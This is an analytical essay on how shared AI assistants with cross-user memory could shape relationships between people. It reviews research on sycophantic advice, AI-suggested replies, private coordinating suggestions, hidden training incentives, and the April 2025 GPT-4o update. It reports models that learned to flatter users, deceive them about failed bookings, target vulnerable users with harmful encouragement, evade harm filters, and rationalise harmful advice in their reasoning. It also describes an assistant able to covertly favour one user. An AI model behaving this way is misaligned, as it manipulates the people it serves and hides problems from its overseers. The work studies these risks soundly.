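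The Habermas Machine also has safeguards that a set of private chats lacks. All members know the system has read their opinions, and they all see the same statement and can object to it. And the participants were discussing political questions, not each other.

Someone has to decide how much each person's view should count. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system for which researchers tried different rules. One gave all members' predicted approval equal weight, and another considered only the member who liked the statement least. The later system at first reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but gave the minority extra weight after the round of criticism. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election,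 which relied on predictions of what each person would accept, did the most to make people approve of the statements.

A statement that everybody accepts may also leave out what they most need to discuss. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Ana and Ben could both approve a summary about "realistic timelines" that never mentions Ben's wish to work under Chloe. *Habermolt* (2026) takes delegation further by having AI representatives deliberate for people. This saves people the time of reading and writing as the discussion develops, but two colleagues using such a system could reach an agreement without speaking to each other.

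A system can give people more control over what the other side sees. *ASIDE* (2026) describes one for couples who want to revisit an old argument by text message. The AI infers what each partner was thinking and feeling, and each partner corrects the AI's account separately before they look at both accounts together. Ten couples tried it, and 13 of the 20 participants had already used AI tools after a conflict, so many people may be getting this kind of help from assistants that have heard only one side.

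### Rewording messages

Suppose Ana drafts a message to Ben that says "This is late again", and the assistant suggests "Could you let me know when this will be ready?" The new wording changes what Ben reads without changing what Ana wants from him. Any writing assistant can do this for a single user, but one that also serves Ben may know that he takes such questions as criticism, or that he would rather hear about a problem bluntly.

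Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested an early form of this help, the short ready-made replies in messaging apps. They had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue online and randomly decided whether each person would see suggested replies. Participants did not know whether their partner had them. The suggestions made up 14.3% of all messages, and people who had them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

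People rated their partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partner used more suggestions. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions gave lower ratings on both. Suspected and actual use were only weakly correlated (0.22), so Ben could write a polite message himself and lose Chloe's goodwill because she thinks an AI wrote it. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, attributes this kind of reaction to the belief that the sender has avoided personal effort.

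In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues changed the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made the conversations more negative than positive ones did. The difference came almost entirely from the suggestions people sent, since it nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded those messages. A developer could thus affect the mood between two people by choosing which replies to offer, though only if the two people send them.

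These were conversations of about seven minutes between strangers, and the suggestions were far simpler than those a current model writes. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) used a language model and let people choose whom to talk to. Their 711 participants discussed controversial topics in 80 sessions, each with several chat rooms of three or four people. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and participants could change rooms during it.

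Some participants received suggested messages based only on their own opinion, while others received suggestions that also took their current group's views into account. The researchers then measured segregation, meaning how far people ended up in rooms with others who agreed with them. Segregation stayed about the same with suggestions based only on the user's opinion, but fell significantly when the suggestions took the group into account. Conversations became more positive, which helped groups with mixed opinions stay together. Many participants used few or none of the suggestions. When the researchers instead told people to follow the same strategy themselves, they found no effect on segregation.

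Of all the experiments on AI in communication, this one comes closest to testing what knowledge of the other side adds. When the AI gave the same kind of help but also drew on other people's views, it changed who stayed in contact with whom, which was an improvement if contact between people who disagree is good. But the participants were strangers, and the views came from the group they were in at the time, not from private chats. It is still unknown whether months of stored confidences would make such suggestions more helpful or more manipulative. Researchers have begun to study similar help in close relationships. *SpeakSoftly* (2026), for example, describes a tool that suggests gentler wording to couples during arguments. Couples used it in staged conflicts and then in real ones for four weeks.

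### Advising each person about the other

If Ana and Ben each ask an assistant for advice about the other, it can make matters worse just by agreeing with whoever is asking, even if it remembers neither conversation.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often chatbots tell both people in a conflict that they were not at fault. They used 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum had blamed the other person, not the poster. The chatbot received the poster's account in one chat and the other person's version in another, and had to say each time whether the writer was at fault. This method comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for whether chatbots excessively affirm people who seek advice.

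In their consumer apps, ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both parties in about 45% of the conflicts, DeepSeek in 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38% and Gemini 3 Flash in 21%. Through the developer interface, which companies use to build models into their own products, ChatGPT cleared both sides in only 20% of cases, while DeepSeek did so in 82%. A company therefore can't judge its own assistant by how the consumer version of the same model behaves. The chatbots had to give a one-word verdict, so they couldn't say that both sides had a point.

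*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. Those who talked to the approving AI rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

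Cheng and colleagues also looked at the letters participants wrote to the other person. After approving replies, 50% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% after disapproving ones. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better and were more inclined to come back for similar advice.

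Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a disapproving one and had no neutral AI, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming and neutral AIs in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, they found no increase in blame toward the other person and no drop in people's ability to take that person's perspective. A single flattering chat may therefore affect Ana's opinion of Ben less than the earlier results suggest.

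Repeated use may still have an effect. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The affirming group was slightly less satisfied with real-life interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The AI kept no memory between sessions, so the difference cannot come from stored knowledge about the participants or anyone they knew.

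Advice from an AI can also help a relationship. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said it had little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half said it helped. Some had come to see a conflict with a parent or partner differently. One credited AI for his relationship with his girlfriend. Several used it less over time because they had learned to handle such conversations themselves. These are the impressions of people who chose to use AI for this purpose, and their parents and partners might have disagreed.

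Cross-user memory could improve the advice. An assistant that had heard Ben's account could tell Ana she was missing something, and it could notice that it had told both of them they were right. But it could also use Ben's chats to tell Ana which arguments he finds hardest to resist, and then do the same for him. Each would then find the other easier to sway. None of the studies of advice, suggested replies or group statements documents a deployed assistant changing two people's relationship by using what one of them told it.

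### Coordinating people through private suggestions

An assistant that advises several people can also coordinate its suggestions. The economist Robert Aumann worked out in 1974 what an intermediary can achieve this way, using the game of chicken as one example. Suppose Ana and Ben each want their own item first on the agenda of a weekly meeting. Each can press for it or give way. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with Ana's value first.

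| | Ben gives way | Ben presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ana presses** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both give way, they reach a compromise worth 6 to each. But if Ana expects Ben to give way, she can get 7 by pressing, and the same is true for Ben. If both press, the meeting is a waste of time.

Without coordination, Ana and Ben might each decide at random. If Ben gives way with probability p, Ana can expect 6p + 2(1 − p) from giving way and 7p from pressing. These are equal at p = 2/3, where she expects 14/3, or about 4.67, either way. The same holds for Ben, so when both give way with probability 2/3, neither gains by changing, and they clash in one week out of nine on average.

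Now the assistant makes a private suggestion to each of them. In half of the weeks it suggests that both give way, in a quarter that only Ana press, and in a quarter that only Ben press. If they follow its suggestions, each gets an average of

½ × 6 + ¼ × 7 + ¼ × 2 = 5.25

Neither Ana nor Ben can gain by ignoring the assistant. When it tells Ana to press, she knows that Ben will give way, so pressing gets her 7 and giving way would get her 6. When it tells her to give way, the chance that it has told Ben the same is ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3, so giving way and pressing are each worth 4.67 to her on average. Aumann used the term "correlated equilibrium" for an arrangement that nobody can gain by disobeying.

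The suggestions have to be private. If Ana could see that the assistant had told Ben to give way, she would press every time. With public suggestions, they could each average at most 4.67, so both benefit when the assistant doesn't show them each other's suggestions.

However, the same method supports very different outcomes. In each row of the next table, neither Ana nor Ben can do better by disobeying.

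| Suggestions | Both give way | Only Ana presses | Only Ben presses | Both press | Ana's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Leaning toward Ana | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 5.35 | 4.85 |
| Always for Ana | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7 | 2 |
| Harmful to both | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The assistant chooses between these rows, so it can make Ben's average anything from 2 to 7, or leave both of them worse off than they would be without it.

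People may not go along with all of this. In a 2010 experiment by the economists John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, people played chicken with private recommendations. They followed the recommendations only if these formed a correlated equilibrium and paid more than playing without them. By that standard, Ana and Ben would probably ignore suggestions that harmed both, and Ben would soon tire of always giving way. The arrangement that favors Ana is more troubling because Ben might accept it, since he still gets more than the 4.67 he could expect without the assistant.

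Duffy and Feltovich also told their players how likely each recommendation was. Ana and Ben would not know this about their assistant, so they would have to rely on trust and how well its advice had worked before. Real colleagues would also disagree about what each outcome is worth. To coordinate them, the assistant would need to learn what both want and keep its advice to one consistent with its advice to the other. That requires cross-user memory, although in the simple game two separate assistants would only need to share a random number.

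Ben could not discover the bias from his own chat. The assistant tells him to press in 25% of the weeks, as it would if it treated him and Ana equally. The only difference he could observe is that Ana presses in 35% of the weeks instead of 25%. He would need about 75 weekly meetings to distinguish that from chance, and by then he would probably have concluded that Ana is pushy.

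## Why training might reward influence over relationships

An assistant that coordinates Ana and Ben could treat them equally or favor one, without anyone at the company that built it choosing either. If replies tend to score better in training when they strain a relationship, or make two people rely on the assistant to manage it, the model can learn to give such replies even if nobody planned it.

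### Better answers, or users who are easier to please

When a developer scores a system by how its users react, the system can raise its score by giving better answers or by changing the users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a news site scores its software on how well it predicts what readers will click. The software can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

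Such a shift isn't always bad. A collision alarm is meant to change its own inputs by getting drivers to brake in time. The news site has a problem because it gave the software a goal without specifying which ways of achieving it were acceptable.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish several things that people tend to run together when they say a system "has an incentive" to do something:

- An incentive for a behaviour is **present** if the behaviour would raise the score.
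- It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is **hidden**.
- The learner **pursues** it if it actually behaves that way.

On the news site, the incentive to drive readers away exists as long as some readers are easier to predict than others. It doesn't affect software that learns from each click separately, because nothing in that software's training connects today's article with who comes back tomorrow. A different training method could make that connection. Even then, the software might not learn to drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles make people leave.

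A developer who sees no bad behaviour therefore can't conclude that the incentive is absent. Some feature of the training may be hiding it, and the developer may not know which one.

### How an outer loop can reveal an incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests to study this. In each, the learner can score well in an intended way or in an unintended way that raises its score only later.

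In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but y₁ is exactly 0 if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for y₂ in the previous round. The learner is scored on its total squared error, which averages σ² + 1 per round if it predicts 0 for both. Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ every time adds about 0.25 to the error on y₂ but removes the error on y₁, so the total averages about 1.25. Whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, the learner therefore does better in the long run by predicting y₂ badly to make y₁ predictable.

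The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. But the researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates more often than it defects, it fails the test, because it has responded to an incentive that should have stayed hidden. Cooperation is harmless in itself, but here it stands in for any behaviour that sacrifices a little now to change the situation later.

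Learners that used ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the software scores each learner on its latest round, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners now often failed. Each learner's objective still counted only its current reward. But a learner that had cooperated one round earlier scored a point higher when the outer loop compared it with the others, so it was more likely to be copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons.

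The incentive appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every round, so a longer view was only part of the explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to have higher current rewards. They found the same effect without an outer loop in Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

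They also simulated a news site where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the site less. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests drifted further overall. Above 60% accuracy, learners from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it, but below that level they caused less. Rotating learners among different copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in the two small tests but not here.

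Because the researchers designed the simulation so that readers could be changed, it can't show how easily real people change. It does show that inspecting an assistant's stated objective isn't enough to find out what its training rewards, because how the developer selects among versions also matters.

### When Ben's rating depends on what Ana heard

With several users, there is another way for a reply to pay off later: through somebody else. Let r_{i,t} be the reward from user i's conversation at time t. The total reward is

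J(θ) = E[ Σ_i Σ_t γ^t r_{i,t} ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the present counts.

Take just two conversations and count both fully. Ana asks for advice about Ben in context x_A and gets reply y_A. Some days later, Ben opens his own chat in state s_B, which covers his mood, what has happened between him and Ana, and whatever the assistant's memory holds. He gets reply y_B in context x_B. Since Ana may have acted on her advice, s_B depends on y_A. The direction in which training should move the weights to raise the total is then

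∇J = E[r_A ∇log p_θ(y_A | x_A)] + E[r_B ∇log p_θ(y_B | x_B)] + E[r_B ∇log p_θ(y_A | x_A)]

Training on each conversation separately produces the first two terms, which make replies to Ana more likely when Ana likes them and replies to Ben more likely when Ben likes them. The last term, the cross term, makes a reply to Ana more likely when Ben later gives a good rating.

If Ben's later rating doesn't depend on what Ana heard, the cross term averages out to zero. If the two know each other, the advice Ana gets can affect Ben in two ways. Ana may treat him differently, or the software may save something from her chat that changes his. User-bound memory prevents only the second. Two colleagues still affect each other when the assistant keeps entirely separate memories for them, and an objective that adds up their ratings would reward the assistant for using that influence. Cross-user memory makes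 the influence easier to exploit, because the assistant can see what state Ben is in before it advises Ana.

In this example, Ana and Ben have quarrelled. Ana talks to the assistant about the quarrel and rates the assistant from 0 to 1, and then Ben does the same. The ratings that follow are invented.

| Assistant's approach | Ana's rating | Ben's later rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives even-handed advice | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
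| Sides with Ana | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Draws both into settling the quarrel through the assistant | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

If the developer trains only on Ana's rating of her own conversation, the assistant scores highest by siding with her. Ana enjoys hearing that she is right, and although this harms Ben, his rating doesn't count. If the developer pools their ratings, siding with Ana scores lowest. This improvement is the main argument for training on the ratings of everyone affected. But even-handed advice still scores lower than getting Ana and Ben to deal with each other through the assistant.

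Giving Ben's rating less weight than Ana's would not make even-handed advice score highest in this example. If λ is the weight on Ben's rating, even-handed advice scores 0.80 + 0.80λ, siding with Ana scores 0.85 + 0.70λ, and drawing both of them in scores 0.78 + 0.90λ. Siding with Ana scores highest when λ is below 0.35, and drawing both in scores highest when it is above. Even-handed advice could score highest with other numbers, but a developer can't count on finding a weight that achieves this, because the ratings leave out something important, which is how well Ana and Ben get along without help.

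Settling a quarrel through an intermediary, such as a mediator, can also be the right thing to do. A developer can't tell from high ratings whether the quarrel is over or will return next week. If the developer adds up ratings over all conversations instead of averaging them, a recurring quarrel can even score higher than a resolved one. If Ana and Ben each have one conversation and rate it 0.80, the total is 1.60. If they instead each come back once a week for four weeks and rate every conversation only 0.60, the total is 4.80.

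### What happened when researchers trained on users' approval

There is good evidence that training can reward a model for siding with the person who is asking, which requires no cross term. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer approving replies, but this does not establish whether a model will learn to exploit that preference.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave feedback, which the researchers converted into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered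 four kinds of use.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success, although the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks so that more users would try it |
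| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training. So did Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters.

The risky-choice setting is the closest to the case of Ana and Ben, because the reward depends on what the user does after reading the advice, and the model learned to influence that choice. In a relationship, some of the later reaction would come from another person, but the structure is similar. Williams and colleagues concede that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic, since their simulated users always had a good time if they went ahead.

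Real users would not all reward harmful support either, so in the therapy setting the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else sound advice. In one illustration, two users had the same problem and differed only in their described character, and the model encouraged only the one described as dependent. The model still targeted vulnerable users when their descriptions no longer said they were gullible.

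Many developers train on the judgements of paid raters, which are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user brings a history into the conversation, and with a shared store, some of that history can come from other people. For example, Ben might mention that Ana never questions what the assistant tells her, which is the sort of cue the model in these experiments learned to use.

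The researchers tried two remedies during training. They first mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, but this had little effect on the harm. They then had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before the trained model could learn from them. No version of this filter they tried was consistently best. Filtering often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched to a less obvious deception. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged people away from booking. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases it let through.

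Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after the harmful training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores of models that still gave harmful advice. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, so its reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem.

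These experiments date from 2024, used models that were small even then, and involved no real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from around the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. That result supports the general mechanism in a setting with lower stakes. However, none of the simulated users knew each other, so the experiments do not directly test a model rewarded by two people at once.

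### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally demonstrated this with real users a few months later, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model aimed to please users, both by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

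OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen. Let the total reward be

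R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂

where R₁ is the primary signal, R₂ is users' approval, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Suppose a flattering reply loses d points on the primary signal compared with an honest one and gains g points in approval. Training favours flattery as soon as w₂g > w₁d. The primary signal can still penalise flattery exactly as before, but it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI has given no weights for the real system, and its account is an early assessment. It also says that the individual changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

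Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the company's openness but said that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. His comment appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

The tests before release are at least as relevant as the reward. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the version based on the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

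Choosing between versions this way is a simple outer loop. Even if each reward covers only one reply, a comparison of return rates depends on everything that happened to users between visits. This loop is much weaker than the population-based training Krueger and colleagues used, which compares and copies learners many times in a single run. GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year. Companies that release a version every few hours, as Cursor can with its coding model, could apply this selection far more often.

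OpenAI also found that the assistant's separate memory of each user had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The company did not report whether anyone's relationships suffered, but an assistant that fuels Ana's anger when she complains about Ben does much the same as the one that sides with her in the invented example.

### What it would take to learn the cross-user incentive

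A system can learn to side with Ana from her approval alone. It can learn to draw in both Ana and Ben only if the reward counts Ben's reaction, the training horizon is long enough to include that reaction, the training method can credit it to the earlier conversation with Ana, and there are enough similar cases for the effect to stand out from chance.

OpenAI's training, as the company describes it, meets none of the first three conditions. The reward signals are based only on the model's responses to a given prompt. Ben's ratings enter the training data only as ratings of what the assistant told Ben.

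Comparisons between released versions come closer to rewarding influence over relationships, because they add up many people's reactions. The result still depends on who gets which version. If Ana has the new version and Ben has the old one, and the advice Ana gets from hers raises Ben's ratings, the increase counts in favour of the old version. If a company gives whole workplaces the same version, both people's reactions count toward it, so the comparison can reward effects that pass between them. A small random sample of ChatGPT's users would include few pairs of colleagues, but with a product sold to teams, it makes sense to switch a whole team at once.

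The need for repetition is a smaller obstacle for a large provider than for a single department. Suppose that drawing people in raises the share of satisfied second users from 80% to 90%, as in the invented example if its ratings are read as shares. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 200 pairs of users for each approach. If the share rose only to 81%, it would take about 25,000 pairs for each. A department of twenty has 190 possible ties, so a model that learned only from that department would struggle to detect even the larger effect unless the same people quarrelled often. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would have enough pairs to detect the smaller one. It would still need to know which users affect each other, and a shared workspace supplies that information.

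Some researchers are deliberately working toward the other conditions. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) observes that the usual methods teach a model to produce target responses, but not to pursue long-term social goals among several parties. The researchers instead had a single model play everyone in a group conversation and learn from how the conversation developed. Their method assigns credit to both whole turns and individual tokens to keep training stable over long dialogues. They tested it in SOTOPIA, a simulation in which characters pursue social goals, and in Werewolf, a party game in which players hide their roles. The paper reports that the models became better at empathy, persuasion and seeking compromise without human supervision. It also reports reward hacking, in which the model found ways to score well without doing what the researchers intended.

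This setup involves several parties and assigns credit over many turns, but the model plays every party, and the game ends when the conversation does. Linking private chats that real colleagues have on different days would go considerably further.

The start-up humans&, founded by former employees of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, wants to take at least part of that step. It raised $480 million in January 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Humans& thinks coordination is the next frontier for AI*. It plans to train a model with long-horizon reinforcement learning, which requires the model to follow through over time, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which involves several people or AI systems. The product is supposed to understand each person's skills, motivations and needs and balance them for the good of the group, whether a family or a company with 10,000 employees.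 Co-founder Yuchen He told TechCrunch that a better memory would give the model a better understanding of its users.

When it made that announcement, humans& had no product, and its plans did not specify whether a reward would link separate private conversations. If the company carries out those plans, its training could still meet the conditions more fully than anything OpenAI has described. The effect would depend largely on how the company scores "the good of the whole". Scoring whether the group still endorses its decisions a year later would reward quite different behavior from scoring how often people bring their decisions to the model.

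### Is current training too short-sighted for this?

There is a reasonable case for not worrying yet, because training a model to influence a relationship over weeks is technically hard. Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, but training became so unstable that the harm was not clearly greater than with one or two. Microsoft notes that a model learning by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to find out what works, and calls this especially problematic for collaboration, which is social, takes a long time and is hard to score.

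Eric Zelikman, the chief executive of humans&, told TechCrunch that companies have optimised chatbots for how much a user immediately likes a reply and how likely the model is to answer correctly. Felicis, one of the company's investors, writes that current models are "caught in short-term learning loops". Both have an interest in making existing models look limited, but their description is much the same as OpenAI's own.

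This is a strong argument against the idea that today's assistants have learned to encourage a quarrel, or to make two colleagues depend on them, for a reward that comes a month later. It doesn't apply to siding with the user, which is rewarded within a single conversation. Training on short-term rewards makes that problem worse, since Ana approves immediately and the damage to her relationship with Ben comes later. An assistant trained this way could harm many relationships without having any tendency to seek influence over them.

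The small tests by Krueger and colleagues are also a reason not to rely too heavily on short-sightedness. Their learners counted only the current reward, yet selection among them led to a preference for later benefits. A company would therefore have to make its whole process short-sighted, including how it picks the version to release, but companies would not want to ignore whether customers stay.

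Developers are not trying to keep assistants short-sighted. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The obvious remedy is to reward what is good for people over a longer period. For an assistant that serves a group, that means also counting later conversations, including some with other members. Training this way could teach the assistant to give Ana advice that she and Ben will both be glad of later. It could also teach it that people who settle everything through the assistant keep coming back. Ratings alone may not show which of these it has learned.

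### What the provider stands to gain

A provider can profit from coming between people even if its model has learned no such tendency. *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* describes why AI companies want their products to know the user. Its author, Bogen, runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and previously worked on AI policy at Meta. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so customers may leave whenever a competitor releases a better one, but an assistant with a long memory of its user is harder to give up. Bogen also expects the cost of computing power to push companies to find new sources of income, such as sponsored products, or to seek as much of their users' attention as possible.

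Bogen writes about individual users, but the argument is stronger for groups. If Ana leaves an assistant that remembers only her, she loses her own history. If she leaves one that her team shares, she also loses what Ben and Chloe have told it about the project, and she can no longer take part in what they arrange there. The whole team would have to move together. Each colleague who joins makes the assistant more useful to the others and harder for any of them to leave. TechCrunch reports that humans& intends to own the collaboration layer itself rather than supply a model for other companies' tools.

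A provider can act on this interest through ordinary product design. It can prompt Ana to invite Ben, make sharing the default, or offer to send him a message when she could have walked over to his desk. None of that requires the model to have learned anything about relationships. A badly chosen reward could also train a model to draw people in, even if its provider would much prefer that it didn't. A company's business model is therefore weak evidence of what its model has learned, and finding no problem in the model is weak evidence that the product around it has none.

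A provider's commercial interest can affect training through what the provider decides to reward. If a company judges new versions by how many people return, or how many teams add members, training can favour whatever keeps a team talking to the model, even if the model knows nothing about the business.

Providers also have reasons to avoid this. A company that charges a fixed monthly price pays for the computing power each conversation uses, so it gains when customers stay but not necessarily when they talk more. An employer that buys the assistant for a whole department wants the work to get done and would object to a tool that prolonged disputes. But this restrains the provider only if the employer can tell that the assistant is responsible. A manager who sees Ana and Ben arguing less in meetings might renew the contract without knowing that they now hardly speak to each other except through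 the assistant.

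## What recommender systems show about changing who hears whom

Long before assistants had memories, social networks' recommender systems were changing how often two people come across each other by suggesting new contacts and ranking posts. Researchers have tested the effects on real users, in one case on more than 20 million of them. These are by far the largest experiments on software that mediates contact between people who know each other, although a feed does not talk privately with both sides of a quarrel as a shared assistant can.

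### Suggesting new contacts on LinkedIn

The professional network LinkedIn shows its members a list called "People You May Know". To rank the names, its software predicts whether a member will invite someone to connect, whether that person will accept, and how much the two will engage with each other once connected. Because of the last prediction, the ranking already depends partly on the relationship two users are likely to have.

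Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave different versions of this software to over 20 million members. Some versions produced more weak ties and others fewer. Members in the 2015 experiment made about 19 million new connections. The 2019 experiment was larger, with over 16 million members, about two billion new connections and 600,000 new jobs.

One measure of a tie's strength was how often the two people exchanged messages. The other was the share of their contacts that they had in common:

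S_ij = M_ij / (D_i + D_j − M_ij − 2)

M_ij is the number of contacts that i and j share, and D_i and D_j are the numbers of contacts each has. Subtracting 2 removes i and j themselves from the count. If Ana has 40 contacts and Ben has 32, including each other, and they share 10, the strength of their tie is 10/60, or about 0.17.

A tie counted as having led to a job if one person joined a company where the other had reported working at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that the contact helped, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often such moves followed different kinds of ties.

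When tie strength was measured by shared contacts, moderately weak ties were the most likely to lead to a job move. The chance rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell. When strength was measured by messages, the ties with the least interaction led to the most moves and those with the most interaction led to the fewest. The chance that any single tie would lead to a move was well below 1%, but across millions of people, a small change in a list of names affected where some of them worked.

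Analyzed without the random assignment, the same data made strong ties appear more useful than weak ones. People who stay in close touch often have similar careers, so they may end up at the same company whether or not either helps the other. A company that studied its assistant's logs could make the same mistake. If colleagues who often ask the assistant about each other also get along well, the advice may be helping, or people who get along may have more to ask about.

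The experiments measured jobs and new connections. They did not test whether members' existing relationships became closer or more distant, the effect that matters most for Ana and Ben.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

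Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the researchers could test separately the effects of starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
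| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held an anti-Zelensky view | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these questions. Switching it off had no detectable effect on these views. Neither change affected affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

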